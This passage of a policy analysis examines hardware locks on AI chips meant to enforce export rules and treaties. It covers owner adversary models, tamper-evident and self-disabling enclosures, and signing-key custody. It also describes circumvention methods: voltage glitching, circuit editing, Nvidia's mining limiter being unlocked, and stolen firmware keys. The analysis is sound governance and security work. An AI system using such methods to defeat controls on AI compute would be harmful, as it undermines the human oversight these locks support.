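All of these designs assume that the chip works as its manufacturer intended, but the chip sits in its owner's building, and the owner has the most to gain from breaking it. The owner can open the machine, practice on spare chips and spend months on the attempt. CNAS calls anyone who tries to get around an on-chip mechanism an "adversary", including a company that only wants to evade a regulation.

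### How far would the owner go?

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and a lock needs different defenses in each.

In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little reason to attack the lock. A cloud company in an allied country might be tempted to run a free program that removed the lock, but it wouldn't pay a laboratory to open its chips. Secure boot and signed firmware are probably enough in this setting. CNAS would also put early firmware licenses on exports to places where smuggling is likely, but only as an extra precaution on sales already planned.

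A covert adversary cheats only if he expects to get away with it. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, describes this kind of attacker, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, applies the idea to AI hardware. The owner has good reason not to cheat when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

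If the owner needs to keep an attack secret, the lock only has to preserve evidence of tampering, provided someone inspects the chips. Petrie and Aarne put domestically regulated AI companies in this group. Such a company would fear whistleblowers, so it could involve only a few trusted employees, and it could alter only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. Even so, dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify its cars to pass emissions tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists.

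An open adversary doesn't care whether anyone discovers the tampering. This could be a smuggler whose chips no inspector will ever see, or a government that leaves a treaty and expels the inspectors. Evidence of tampering is useless against such an adversary, so the chip has to disable itself before the lock is defeated. Petrie and Aarne think that a state openly attacking the lock might assign thousands of experts to the task. A government can also switch from covert to open tampering in a day, and it would keep its chips, so a lock that enforces a treaty has to be strong enough to withstand open attack after the treaty collapses.

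### One chip or ten thousand

An owner gains very little by defeating the lock on one chip in a laboratory. At the useful speed assumed earlier, ten unlocked chips would need almost 800 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while 10,000 would need 289 days. Petrie therefore designed his security blocks to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. The main adversary he considers is a secret, non-state project with hardware expertise and a billion dollars. He treats a state that openly attacks its chips as a more ambitious case.

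A billion dollars spread over 10,000 chips is $100,000 each, probably more than the chips cost. For cost alone to stop such a project, breaking the lock would have to cost more than that per chip. Petrie and Aarne also list other limits, namely the time each modification takes, the supply of equipment and the success rate. If one workstation can unlock one chip a day, it would need 27 years to unlock 10,000 chips, but a hundred workstations could finish in 100 days. If half the attempts ruined the chip, the project would need 20,000 chips and 200 days. A rich state could manage that, so against such a state the lock would mainly give other governments time to respond.

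This arithmetic doesn't apply to flaws that software can exploit. A skilled team might need a year to find a mistake in the firmware, but it could then use the same program on every chip of that model at almost no extra cost. A stolen signing key has the same effect, and so does a badly written rule: if a disguised training job passes as ordinary use on one chip, it passes on all of them. Petrie and Aarne therefore want flexHEG to be secure against attacks that don't involve opening the hardware, but only resistant to those that do.

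Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that chips should stop working unless they receive regular updates, since an owner could otherwise refuse the update that repairs a flaw. This helps only if the manufacturer learns of the flaw and the flaw doesn't also let the owner skip the update check.

An owner could try voltage glitching, which means briefly disturbing the chip's power supply while the chip checks a signature. This can make the check accept altered firmware. The owner needs physical access to each board but can keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and each took a minute, success would take about 17 hours on average. Designers can repeat the check to make this harder. If two independent checks both had to fail during the same attempt, the average would rise to almost two years.

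### Seals and inspections

A tamper-evident enclosure is packaging that nobody can remove from the chip without leaving visible damage. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and CNAS considers it a relatively feasible next step after firmware. Petrie and colleagues think even existing H100s could be fitted with one. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing methods from the monitoring of nuclear materials, such as seals and the round-the-clock cameras that data centers typically already have.

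People can defeat some seals, apparently including ones from the Cold War. But an owner who wants a useful number of unlocked chips has to do it many times. Suppose a company with 20,000 chips has tampered with 200 of them, or 1 percent, and inspectors examine 300 chips at random:

chance of examining at least one altered chip = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

If the inspectors recognized only half of the altered chips they examined, they would still have a 78 percent chance of catching the company. If the company altered only ten chips and the inspectors recognized every altered chip they examined, the chance would fall to 14 percent, but ten chips hardly matter. Random inspections therefore work best against large-scale tampering. They require a complete list of chips, and the regulator has to treat a missing chip as seriously as a broken seal.

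Ansari argues, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification work, that the right standard for governance hardware is tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper-proofing. Similarly, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guards and inspections rather than relying on seals or hardware keys alone. Inspectors would check that devices are genuine and correctly wired, but wouldn't have to examine the circuits inside each chip.

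Petrie and Aarne also argue that a lock can be useful without being perfect, but their precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, is a poor one. They say surprise inspections under the convention make secret violations harder. The convention has no standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it.

### Enclosures that disable the chip

Where nobody can inspect the chips, the enclosure has to detect a break-in and respond. In a typical design, a mesh of fine conductors runs through the walls, and a circuit constantly measures its electrical properties. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes the reading. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and rapid changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors working when the chip is unplugged.

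Once the sensors raise an alarm, the chip has to delete its secret keys and disable itself before the attacker can reach the lock. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do the second part:

- Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through critical parts. Manufacturers could add these to existing designs.
- A new chip could contain thousands or millions of tiny fuses and stop working once they were set.
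- A small electrical pulse could ignite nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, on the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

Another design, called a physically unclonable function, needs no battery. Small manufacturing differences give every enclosure slightly different electrical properties, from which the chip can derive a secret key. Breaking the enclosure changes these properties and destroys the key, so the chip can no longer sign attestations or decrypt its firmware. But a decrypted copy of the firmware might work on every opened chip, and Petrie and Aarne point out that one employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Deriving the key may also take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds.

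The best-tested enclosures protect small cryptographic processors. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken them, although an older IBM device was broken. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a state likely could, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Without an estimate, nobody can say whether an enclosure would stop a state from unlocking 10,000 chips or only slow it down. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips, which might provide some cost figures.

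Those chips have much weaker physical protection. In 2025, researchers with physical access to commercial secure-computing hardware broke its protections. A vendor may not have promised to prevent such attacks. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential mode could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Physical attacks matter most for attestation, because an owner who extracts a chip's private key can sign false reports about its firmware or the licenses it has used, though he still can't forge a license.

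An enclosure also doesn't help if someone diverts bare AI chips before final assembly, because they could then use the chips without restrictions. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing each AI chip cryptographically with one secure processor, so that the chip can't run without it.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A small cryptographic processor is much easier to seal than an AI chip, which can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat and has to exchange large amounts of data with neighboring chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both cooling and fast connections as difficulties, because heat and data have to pass through the enclosure's wall.

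One option is a solid metal wall that carries the heat away. Petrie and colleagues calculate the effect of putting 2 centimeters of copper between a 700-watt chip and its cooling system. The temperature difference across the copper is

power × thickness ÷ (area × conductivity) = 700 × 0.02 ÷ (0.00082 × 401) ≈ 42.6°C.

With the outer surface at 20°C, the chip would run at a little over 62°C. At 1,200 watts through the same area, it would be 73°C hotter than the surface and reach 93°C, though a larger chip would spread the heat better. Air cooling needs openings, which might also admit an attacker's instruments. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metalized foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

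Larger enclosures are easier to design, since they don't have to fit tightly around each chip, but they make repairs harder. Hardware caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, as Petrie and Aarne note. At that run's rate of hardware faults, a sealed machine with eight chips would have one about every 11 months, and a sealed rack of 72 about every 38 days. Replacing the faulty part would mean opening the seal. The manufacturer could instead include spare chips and let the software route around broken ones. That is simpler in Nvidia's racks, where chips connect through central switches, than in Google's clusters, where a broken chip leaves a gap in the network grid. A large enclosure also gives an attacker more chips for each successful break-in.

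False alarms could be very expensive if the response is permanent. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne consider a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent tolerable in typical circumstances and 5 percent if regulations require it. Suppose each enclosure destroys its chip by mistake once in 100 years on average. A cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year, or 5 percent of its stock over five years. These losses would use up the 5 percent allowance, leaving nothing for the enclosures themselves.

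Keeping the rate that low might be difficult. Petrie and colleagues warn that high temperatures could upset the sensors' calibration. In their design, losing battery power also triggers the response, so a chip that sat too long in a warehouse could destroy itself. Less sensitive sensors would cause fewer accidents but make it easier for an attacker to tamper undetected. Where inspectors have access, it might make more sense for the chip to shut down until they can examine it, rather than destroy itself.

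### Thousands of locks instead of one wall

Petrie's security blocks rely less on a physical barrier, because the owner has to defeat thousands of them on every chip. The owner could try a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits, but most common versions of this tool can't resolve features as small as those on leading AI chips. Petrie would also place the lock's transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a slip could ruin the chip. Each block would have several meters tracking its allowance, so that changing one wouldn't be enough.

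The protection this gives depends on how often an edit damages the chip. If an attacker has to alter 5,000 blocks, and each edit has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip undamaged, he will succeed on fewer than one chip in 100. If the chance is 99.99 percent, he will succeed on about 60. Nobody can measure the true rate while the design exists only on paper. Chip makers already sell processors with some faulty units switched off, so an attacker might be able to tolerate some damage.

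A voltage glitch could affect many blocks at once because they share a power supply. Petrie proposes having each block perform its checks at a random time and adding glitch detectors that reset the allowance when they detect a disturbance. An overly sensitive detector would take away an honest owner's license whenever the power supply was unsteady.

None of this helps if someone has tampered with the chips before delivery. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the design. By the same arithmetic as for the inspections, if 1 percent of the chips were altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including one. But the alteration would be detected only if the images showed it, and taking chips apart destroys them, so the chips that go into use remain unchecked.

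A flaw in the approved design would be harder to find, because every chip would match the reference. Petrie and Aarne consider this a serious problem for treaties. The states under verification might help design the lock, and one could introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available ways to check how chips are made. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of defense.

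### Which owners could each design stop?

The table gives a rough judgment for each design. A smuggler without a laboratory is easier to stop than a state, even though both are open adversaries.

| Design | Minimally adversarial owner | Covert owner | Open adversary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware license on existing chips | Probably | Doubtful without seals and inspections | Perhaps a smuggler with few resources; not a state | Secure boot is in wide use, but vendors did not build it to resist the owner |
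| Firmware license with seals and inspections | Probably | Plausibly, if the inspectors have full access | No better than firmware alone | Inspectors use seals on nuclear materials; their use on AI chips is a proposal |
| Thousands of security blocks | Probably | Plausibly, including a billion-dollar project | Might delay a state | Argument only |
| Enclosure that disables the chip | Probably, but perhaps not worth the cost | Plausibly | Probably a smuggler; might delay a state | Certified for small processors; only argued for AI chips |

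FlexHEG, with its sealed enclosure, belongs in the last row. Petrie and colleagues described work on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, but they didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements.

Export control may therefore need a stronger lock than domestic rules on AI companies would. Seals might be enough in a company's data center, which inspectors can visit. Inspectors can't visit smuggled chips, and a smuggler who can't break the lock could sell the chips to a government that can.

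## How have earlier firmware limits on computer chips fared?

Several companies have sold processors with features or speed locked by software, so there is some evidence of how owners respond to such locks. The closest precedent for a limit on AI workloads is Lite Hash Rate (LHR), which Nvidia introduced in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. Like a per-run cap, LHR had to recognize one kind of work without restricting others. Miners could get around it on most cards within 15 months. Intel, IBM and Nvidia have also charged customers to unlock features or capacity, an arrangement closer to a simple on/off license.

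### How Lite Hash Rate worked

Ethereum was the most popular cryptocurrency to mine on graphics cards (GPUs). It paid miners for repeatedly running a hash function, a calculation that scrambles its input, until one of them found an acceptable result. Graphics cards were good at this, and miners bought so many during the 2021 chip shortage that gamers struggled to find any. A card's hash rate is the number of attempts it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

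On February 18, 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card's driver, the software through which the operating system controls it, would look for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50 percent (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, that meant a drop from 40–45 MH/s to 20–25 MH/s. Games would run at full speed. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners, without display outputs, so it could still earn money from them.

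The limit depended on the chip and the card's firmware as well as the driver. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo, who described a "secure handshake" between the three that would prevent anyone from removing the limit. The system checked Nvidia's signature on both the driver and the firmware, much as secure boot does. It also checked for other signs of a mining machine, such as a card with no monitor attached or an unusually narrow connection to the rest of the computer.

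### The driver without the limit

Nvidia undid its own limit in less than a month. In March it gave developers and members of a Windows preview program a test driver that lacked part of the throttling code. Nvidia said it had included code meant for internal development by mistake (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The signature check accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who already had copies could keep using it indefinitely because it had no expiry date.

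The damage was smaller than it might have been because the driver worked only on Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux, and because the remaining checks still slowed some machines.

Nvidia's fix was a form of rollback protection. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that new RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would require driver 466.27 or later, which ruled out the flawed driver. Smith guessed that Nvidia had set one or two fuses on the new chips so that they would refuse older firmware, which would enforce the driver requirement.

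The flawed driver had the higher version number, 470.05, because Nvidia develops several series of drivers side by side. A chip that only refused drivers with lower version numbers would have accepted the flawed driver and rejected the repaired one. A rollback counter therefore has to record which releases the manufacturer considers safe, separately from the version numbers that customers see. Owners of cards that Nvidia had already sold could also keep using the flawed March driver after the repair.

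### From half speed to full speed

Nvidia extended the limit to more models on May 18, 2021 (The Block, *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners*, 2021). Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it would apply only to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would carry an LHR label. Cards that customers had already bought kept their full hash rate. By the quarter that ended on August 1, LHR cards made up more than 80 percent of Nvidia's shipments of that generation of gaming GPUs (Nvidia, *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, 2021).

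That same month NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced a partial workaround that reached 70 percent of full speed. A card capable of 100 MH/s went from 50 to 70, recovering two fifths of the lost speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes how other miners ran Ethereum and a second cryptocurrency at the same time to use the rest of the card's capacity. The limit was weak because its detection was imperfect. Nvidia had limited one algorithm, and the card could still run at full speed on anything the driver didn't recognize.

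In May 2022 NiceHash said its software could restore full speed on every LHR card except the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports that a Polish technology site, Benchmark.pl, independently confirmed this. The two exceptions had come out that year with a third version of the limit. Later that month NiceHash claimed 90 percent of full speed on those two cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

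Nobody outside NiceHash seems to know which weakness it used to remove the limit fully. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* presumes that the company kept its method secret so that Nvidia couldn't fix the weakness. NiceHash may have disguised mining as other work or disabled the check itself. A disguise wouldn't work against a plain on/off license on an AI chip, because the license applies to all work, but a way to disable the check could.

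On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining, and about a month later Nvidia released a driver without the mining limit. PC Gamer tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti by mining Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum that uses nearly the same algorithm. With the new driver, the card's mining speed rose from 75 to over 103 MH/s. The old driver had therefore reduced the speed by about 27 percent instead of the advertised 50, perhaps because the mining program already included a partial workaround.

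It is hard to tell how much the limit helped gamers. Nvidia said in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* (2022) that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs. In *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, Shilov (2022) thought the limit had somewhat reduced the cards' appeal to miners even though several mining programs had broken it. That seems plausible, since for months miners could get at most 70 percent of an LHR card's full Ethereum mining speed. But Nvidia's special mining cards, which brought in $266 million in the quarter to August 2021, may also have drawn some miners away from gaming cards, and cryptocurrency prices changed a great deal over the same period.

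Nvidia has continued to limit its consumer cards since then, partly to satisfy export rules. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* reports that the Chinese card has the same basic specifications as the standard RTX 5090, but a rated AI speed of 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352, a cut of 29 percent. A claim that the Chinese card also detects AI and mining jobs and locks up after three seconds comes from a single forum user before the launch. Peddie (2026), in *Second best not good enough, says China*, says that Nvidia locked the AI speed of the card's successor in firmware. It is unclear how well these newer limits have held up against owners trying to bypass them.

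### Paying to unlock what is already there

Intel built a lock that resembles the proposed operating licenses more closely. It announced the plan in 2021, according to TechSpot, as Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it Intel On Demand. Some of its Xeon server processors contained accelerators (circuits for jobs such as encryption and moving data) that stayed off until the customer paid. The customer loaded a signed activation file into the processor, which checked the signature and stored the file in its permanent memory. Customers could pay once or according to use.

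Server buyers objected to paying extra for circuits they already owned. Intel seems to have dropped the pay-as-you-go scheme, although the evidence is indirect. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the project's public code repository became read-only in November 2025 and that Intel removed most of the documents from its website. Intel offered the scheme on the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon but not on the Xeon 6 line that followed, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Intel had tried something similar about 15 years earlier, when it sold activation codes for extra cache memory and other features on one cheap Pentium. Reviewers and enthusiasts panned that service and it soon disappeared, according to TechRadar.

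Both Intel schemes appear to have failed because customers disliked them, so their failure is little evidence of whether a determined owner could have forged an activation or bypassed the check. It does show that a technically workable lock can fail commercially if buyers see no benefit in it and can choose a processor without one.

IBM has had much more success with its mainframes, the large computers that banks and airlines use for transactions. For more than two decades it has delivered machines with more processors than the customer has paid to use. The machine's internal code, which IBM controls, holds a record of how many processors may run and how fast. A customer who needs more capacity buys a new record, which can be permanent or cover a limited period such as a seasonal peak. Another type of record activates spare processors if the customer's main site fails.

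A customer could save a lot of money by activating the dormant processors in an IBM mainframe without paying. But mainframe customers depend on IBM for repairs, updates and software, and much of that software costs more on a machine with more active capacity. Customers who bypassed the lock would risk losing their contracts and possibly being sued. Those who pay can add capacity within minutes instead of waiting for new equipment. IBM still sells capacity this way, probably at least as much because of these incentives as because of the strength of the lock.

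The licensing lock in Nvidia's virtual GPU software has survived despite known ways around it. The software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The driver inside each virtual machine gets a license from a server, run by the customer or by Nvidia, and must keep renewing it. A virtual machine that can't get a license starts at full speed and slows down after about 20 minutes.

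The check runs in replaceable software on the customer's machines, so it is much easier to attack than a check inside the chip. Hobbyists have written programs that imitate the license server, and others have enabled the feature on consumer cards for which Nvidia doesn't offer it. Nvidia still sells the licenses. A hospital or an engineering firm would presumably rather pay than run unauthorized software and lose technical support.

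### Which lessons carry over to AI chips?

Nvidia's accidental driver release is the most direct warning for AI chip licensing, because one signed firmware release without the license check could defeat the licensing in the same way. The issuer couldn't stop the affected chips by refusing to renew their licenses, because the firmware wouldn't check for one. The manufacturer could reduce the risk by signing test firmware with a separate key that chips sold to customers don't accept.

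The partial workarounds, by contrast, are a problem for per-run caps but not for plain licenses. Nvidia's engineers also had an easier detection task than the designers of a cap would, because every Ethereum miner had to run the same published algorithm for the network to accept the results. An AI developer can rewrite a training program in many ways and still end up with a useful model.

Miners could see from the on-screen hash rate within moments whether a trick had beaten the mining limit, so they could try one after another. AI developers might not have this advantage. A cap that stopped the job on the spot would give them the same immediate feedback, but a monitor that quietly stored its findings for a later audit would not.

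The buyers are also very different. Nvidia's gaming cards went to huge numbers of people who had no contract with the company and would never see an inspector, and one firm's software could unlock the cards for all of them. Data center chips go mainly to large companies that, like IBM's mainframe customers, want repairs, updates and a place in line for the next generation. A smuggler who buys through a shell company has no such relationship with the chipmaker to protect, so the experience with miners is the better guide to how smugglers would behave.

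The gain from unlocking a chip is much larger in AI, however. Smith put the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at around $5 a day in March 2021, so the limit cost a miner at least $2.50 a day. If an AI chip earns $2 an hour, an expired license would cost its owner $48 a day, or about $175 million a year for 10,000 chips. An owner facing such losses could pay a laboratory to attack the hardware itself, which would have made no sense for a single gaming card. Intruders who stole data from Nvidia in 2022 demanded that it remove the mining limit, and limits on AI chips would probably attract similar attempts because far more money is at stake.

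Nvidia also needed its limit for only about a year and a half, until Ethereum mining ended. The second version of the limit kept miners below full speed for almost a year, but the third lasted less than five months before NiceHash reached 90 percent of full speed. An AI chip may be useful for five years or more, and demand for computing power is unlikely to disappear the way Ethereum mining did. If locks on AI chips lasted no longer than Nvidia's did, owners could use the chips without restriction for most of their working lives.

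## Who would hold the signing keys, and what if they were stolen or misused?

In 2021, Nvidia mistakenly released a driver with a genuine signature that removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining. Someone who stole a signing key could produce such software at will. A licensing scheme has two keys worth stealing: the license issuer's key, which signs operating licenses, and the chip manufacturer's key, which signs firmware.

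Manufacturers already hold their firmware keys. Petrie argues in his firmware paper that they probably shouldn't also decide who gets a license, because refusing a customer is bad publicity, which gives them a conflict of interest. He would leave that decision to one or more regulators.

### What a thief could do with each key

A thief with the issuer's key could sign licenses for any chip they controlled, with allowances as large as the chip would accept. The issuer might not notice, because chips check licenses offline. It would be most likely to detect the misuse if an attestation showed that a chip had used a license missing from the issuer's records.

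The thief could also sabotage other people's chips. In the firmware design, a chip accepts only license IDs higher than any it has used before. If an intruder loaded a forged license with the highest possible ID, the chip would reject every genuine license after that.

The firmware key is more powerful because its holder could sign firmware that skips the license check or contains a different public key for the issuer. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on vehicle security hardware, describes the same danger, in which an attacker with one stolen key could install malicious but validly signed firmware across a whole fleet. Petrie adds that an attacker might not need the key if he could get an employee of the manufacturer to plant a backdoor.

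Strict control over licenses achieves little if the firmware key is easier to obtain. Even if seven governments had to approve every license, a single company could still sign firmware that skipped the license check, and its home government might be able to order it to do so. Petrie's security blocks avoid this problem because they check licenses in circuitry that no firmware update can change. FlexHEG keeps its rules in firmware but can require several governments to sign each version.

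### Guarding and replacing keys

Large organizations usually keep signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs files without revealing the key. An intruder can't easily copy the key, but one who takes over the computer that sends requests to the module can have it sign unauthorized licenses. The issuer should therefore cap the number of signatures per day and compare the signed licenses with its list of approved chips.

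A manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year can keep its key in a vault between them, but the license issuer's key would be in constant use. Carmakers handle a similar problem by using a root key to authorize intermediate keys for everyday signing, according to *Automotive HSMs*. If a thief takes an intermediate key, the carmaker can authorize a new one, but it must also revoke the old key so that cars no longer accept it.

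Revocation works best when the device's owner wants it, which an AI chip owner holding a stolen signing key would not. The manufacturer could release firmware with a new public key, and honest owners would install it, but the thief would keep the old firmware and go on forging licenses. FlexHEG's licenses can specify a minimum firmware version, but the thief would set that minimum to the version he was running, so the stolen key could keep working on his chips for as long as they lasted.

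Petrie suggests limiting the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips. If an issuer divided a million chips into ten equal batches, one stolen key would expose 100,000 of them. That is still ten times the number his design is meant to protect, and a thief could take several keys at once if the issuer kept them in the same place.

Separate keys are also awkward to combine with his other precaution, fixing the public key in the chip's wiring so that nobody can program in a wrong one later. Each batch would need a change to at least one of the masks, the stencils used to print the circuits. Once a chip is made, no update can replace its key. The designer could wire in several public keys and add a fuse to retire each one. But an owner might stop the chip from burning a fuse, and a saboteur who burned them all would permanently disable the chip.

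### Two real thefts

Nvidia confirmed that intruders breached its systems on February 23, 2022, and took employee credentials and proprietary information, according to FOX Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. The group responsible, LAPSUS$, published two code-signing certificates that Nvidia had used for Windows software. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* reports that the first malware signed with them appeared a day later.

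Both certificates had expired, in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* traces this to Microsoft's 2015 decision to keep accepting some older certificates so that old devices would still work. Administrators could block the stolen certificates with an advanced Windows setting. When the article appeared, Microsoft had not yet blocked them for everyone, which might have disabled some genuine older drivers. The certificates were for Windows software, so they wouldn't have let anyone sign GPU firmware.

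In 2023, intruders stole the more dangerous kind of key from Micro-Star International (MSI), which makes PC motherboards and laptops. MSI used the key to sign UEFI firmware, the software that starts a PC. Schneier (2023), in *Micro-Star International Signing Key Stolen*, reports a warning from security researcher Alex Matrosov that MSI couldn't revoke keys as Dell or HP could, because it lacked automated patching like theirs.

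Matrosov's company, Binarly, also found private keys for Intel Boot Guard among the leaked files. Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key, which the manufacturer has burned into fuses. MSI couldn't change those fuses on PCs it had already sold, so the risk remains until owners replace the machines. Exploiting the leak still takes skill, because an outsider has to get altered firmware onto someone else's PC, but if the signing keys for a licensed AI chip leaked, the chip's owner could install altered firmware directly.

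### When lawful chips stop

The opposite danger is lockout. If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's key, all the chips that relied on it would stop for good once their licenses ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, though each backup gives thieves another target. An intruder who took over the issuer's servers could block renewals and demand a ransom without obtaining the key. A government could withhold licenses to win a trade dispute. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, a stoppage would cost the owners of 100,000 chips $4.8 million a day.

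Ordinary mistakes have caused lockouts in other products. On March 7, 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world because Oculus had let a software certificate expire. The expired certificate also blocked the normal update system, so owners had to download and install by hand a fix that Oculus released the next day.

VMware, which makes software for running virtual machines on servers, had a similar failure in 2008. It had left an expiry check from a test version in an update for customers. On August 12, servers with that update stopped being able to start virtual machines, although those already running continued. VMware had a patch ready in about a day, and some customers got around the problem by setting their clocks back. A chip designed to prevent tampering by its owner wouldn't allow that workaround.

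A lockout can last much longer when the company that could end it denies responsibility. In 2022, several trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag wouldn't start after an independent workshop had serviced them, and some stood idle for months. The workshop hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who got the trains running again. In December 2023, the researchers disclosed that the software contained conditions for disabling a train, including a long stay at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. Newag denied adding them. The railways got their trains back because outsiders could break the lock, but a well-designed AI chip would prevent outsiders from doing that.

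### How many signatures should a license need?

Several key holders can share the issuer's power. Under a k-of-n rule, a license is valid once any k of the n holders have signed it. Petrie gives the example of requiring signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators. The chip would store all n public keys and count the valid signatures from different signers.

A forger then has to steal k keys. To block a license, enough signers have to refuse that fewer than k are left, which takes n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the number at n − k, but that would leave exactly k signers, who could still issue the license. The two requirements always have the same sum:

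k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1.

So if the number of signers stays the same, making a license harder to forge also makes it easier to block.

The illustrative odds in the table assume that each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, that each signer has a 1 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign on a given day, and that all these events are independent.

| Rule | Keys needed to forge | Refusals needed to block | Chance of enough thefts in a year | Chance of a blocked license on a given day |
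|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 in a million | 3 in 100 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 in a billion | 3 in 100,000 |

The 5-of-7 rule does better than the 2-of-3 rule on both counts because it has more signers. In practice the events wouldn't be independent. Seven signers who used the same model of HSM would share its flaws, and allied governments would probably refuse together.

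Requiring more signatures would also add work. The hardware lock already requires about 23,000 licenses a second for a company with 100,000 chips, and under a 5-of-7 rule five separate bodies would have to sign each one. Cryptographic methods can combine their contributions into one ordinary signature, so the chip would check only one, but all five bodies would still have to take part.

### Rival states as signers

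If the United States, China and a group of other countries each held one key, a rule requiring all three signatures would let any of them stop the others' chips by refusing to sign. The others would presumably retaliate until every chip had stopped. A rule requiring only two signatures would let two of them shut out the third.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEG could instead accept a license from any one of a set of major states, so that disabling anyone's chips would require all of them to agree. This gives the best protection against lockout, because each state could always license the chips on its own territory. But each state could also exempt its own companies from an agreed limit, a smuggler would need only one friendly government, and one stolen key would unlock every chip. The option might work against terrorists, whom presumably none of the states would license, but it couldn't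 hold the states themselves to a treaty.

Adding signers doesn't necessarily remove the political veto. If two rival blocs held three keys each, a neutral country held the seventh, and a license needed five signatures, either bloc could block it, because the other bloc and the neutral country would have only four signatures between them. If four signatures were enough, the neutral country would decide every dispute between the blocs. Both would have to trust it, and each would have a strong reason to put pressure on it.

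States may also want proof that a rival has not issued a license, since a government could report some chips missing and then secretly license them for a hidden data center. Petrie and colleagues point out that it is much harder to prove that a license doesn't exist than to prove that one does. For firmware updates, Petrie and Aarne think that proving a negative would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key. The same should apply to licenses, so the evidence would have to cover every backup copy of the key too.

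### Approving changes to flexHEG's rules

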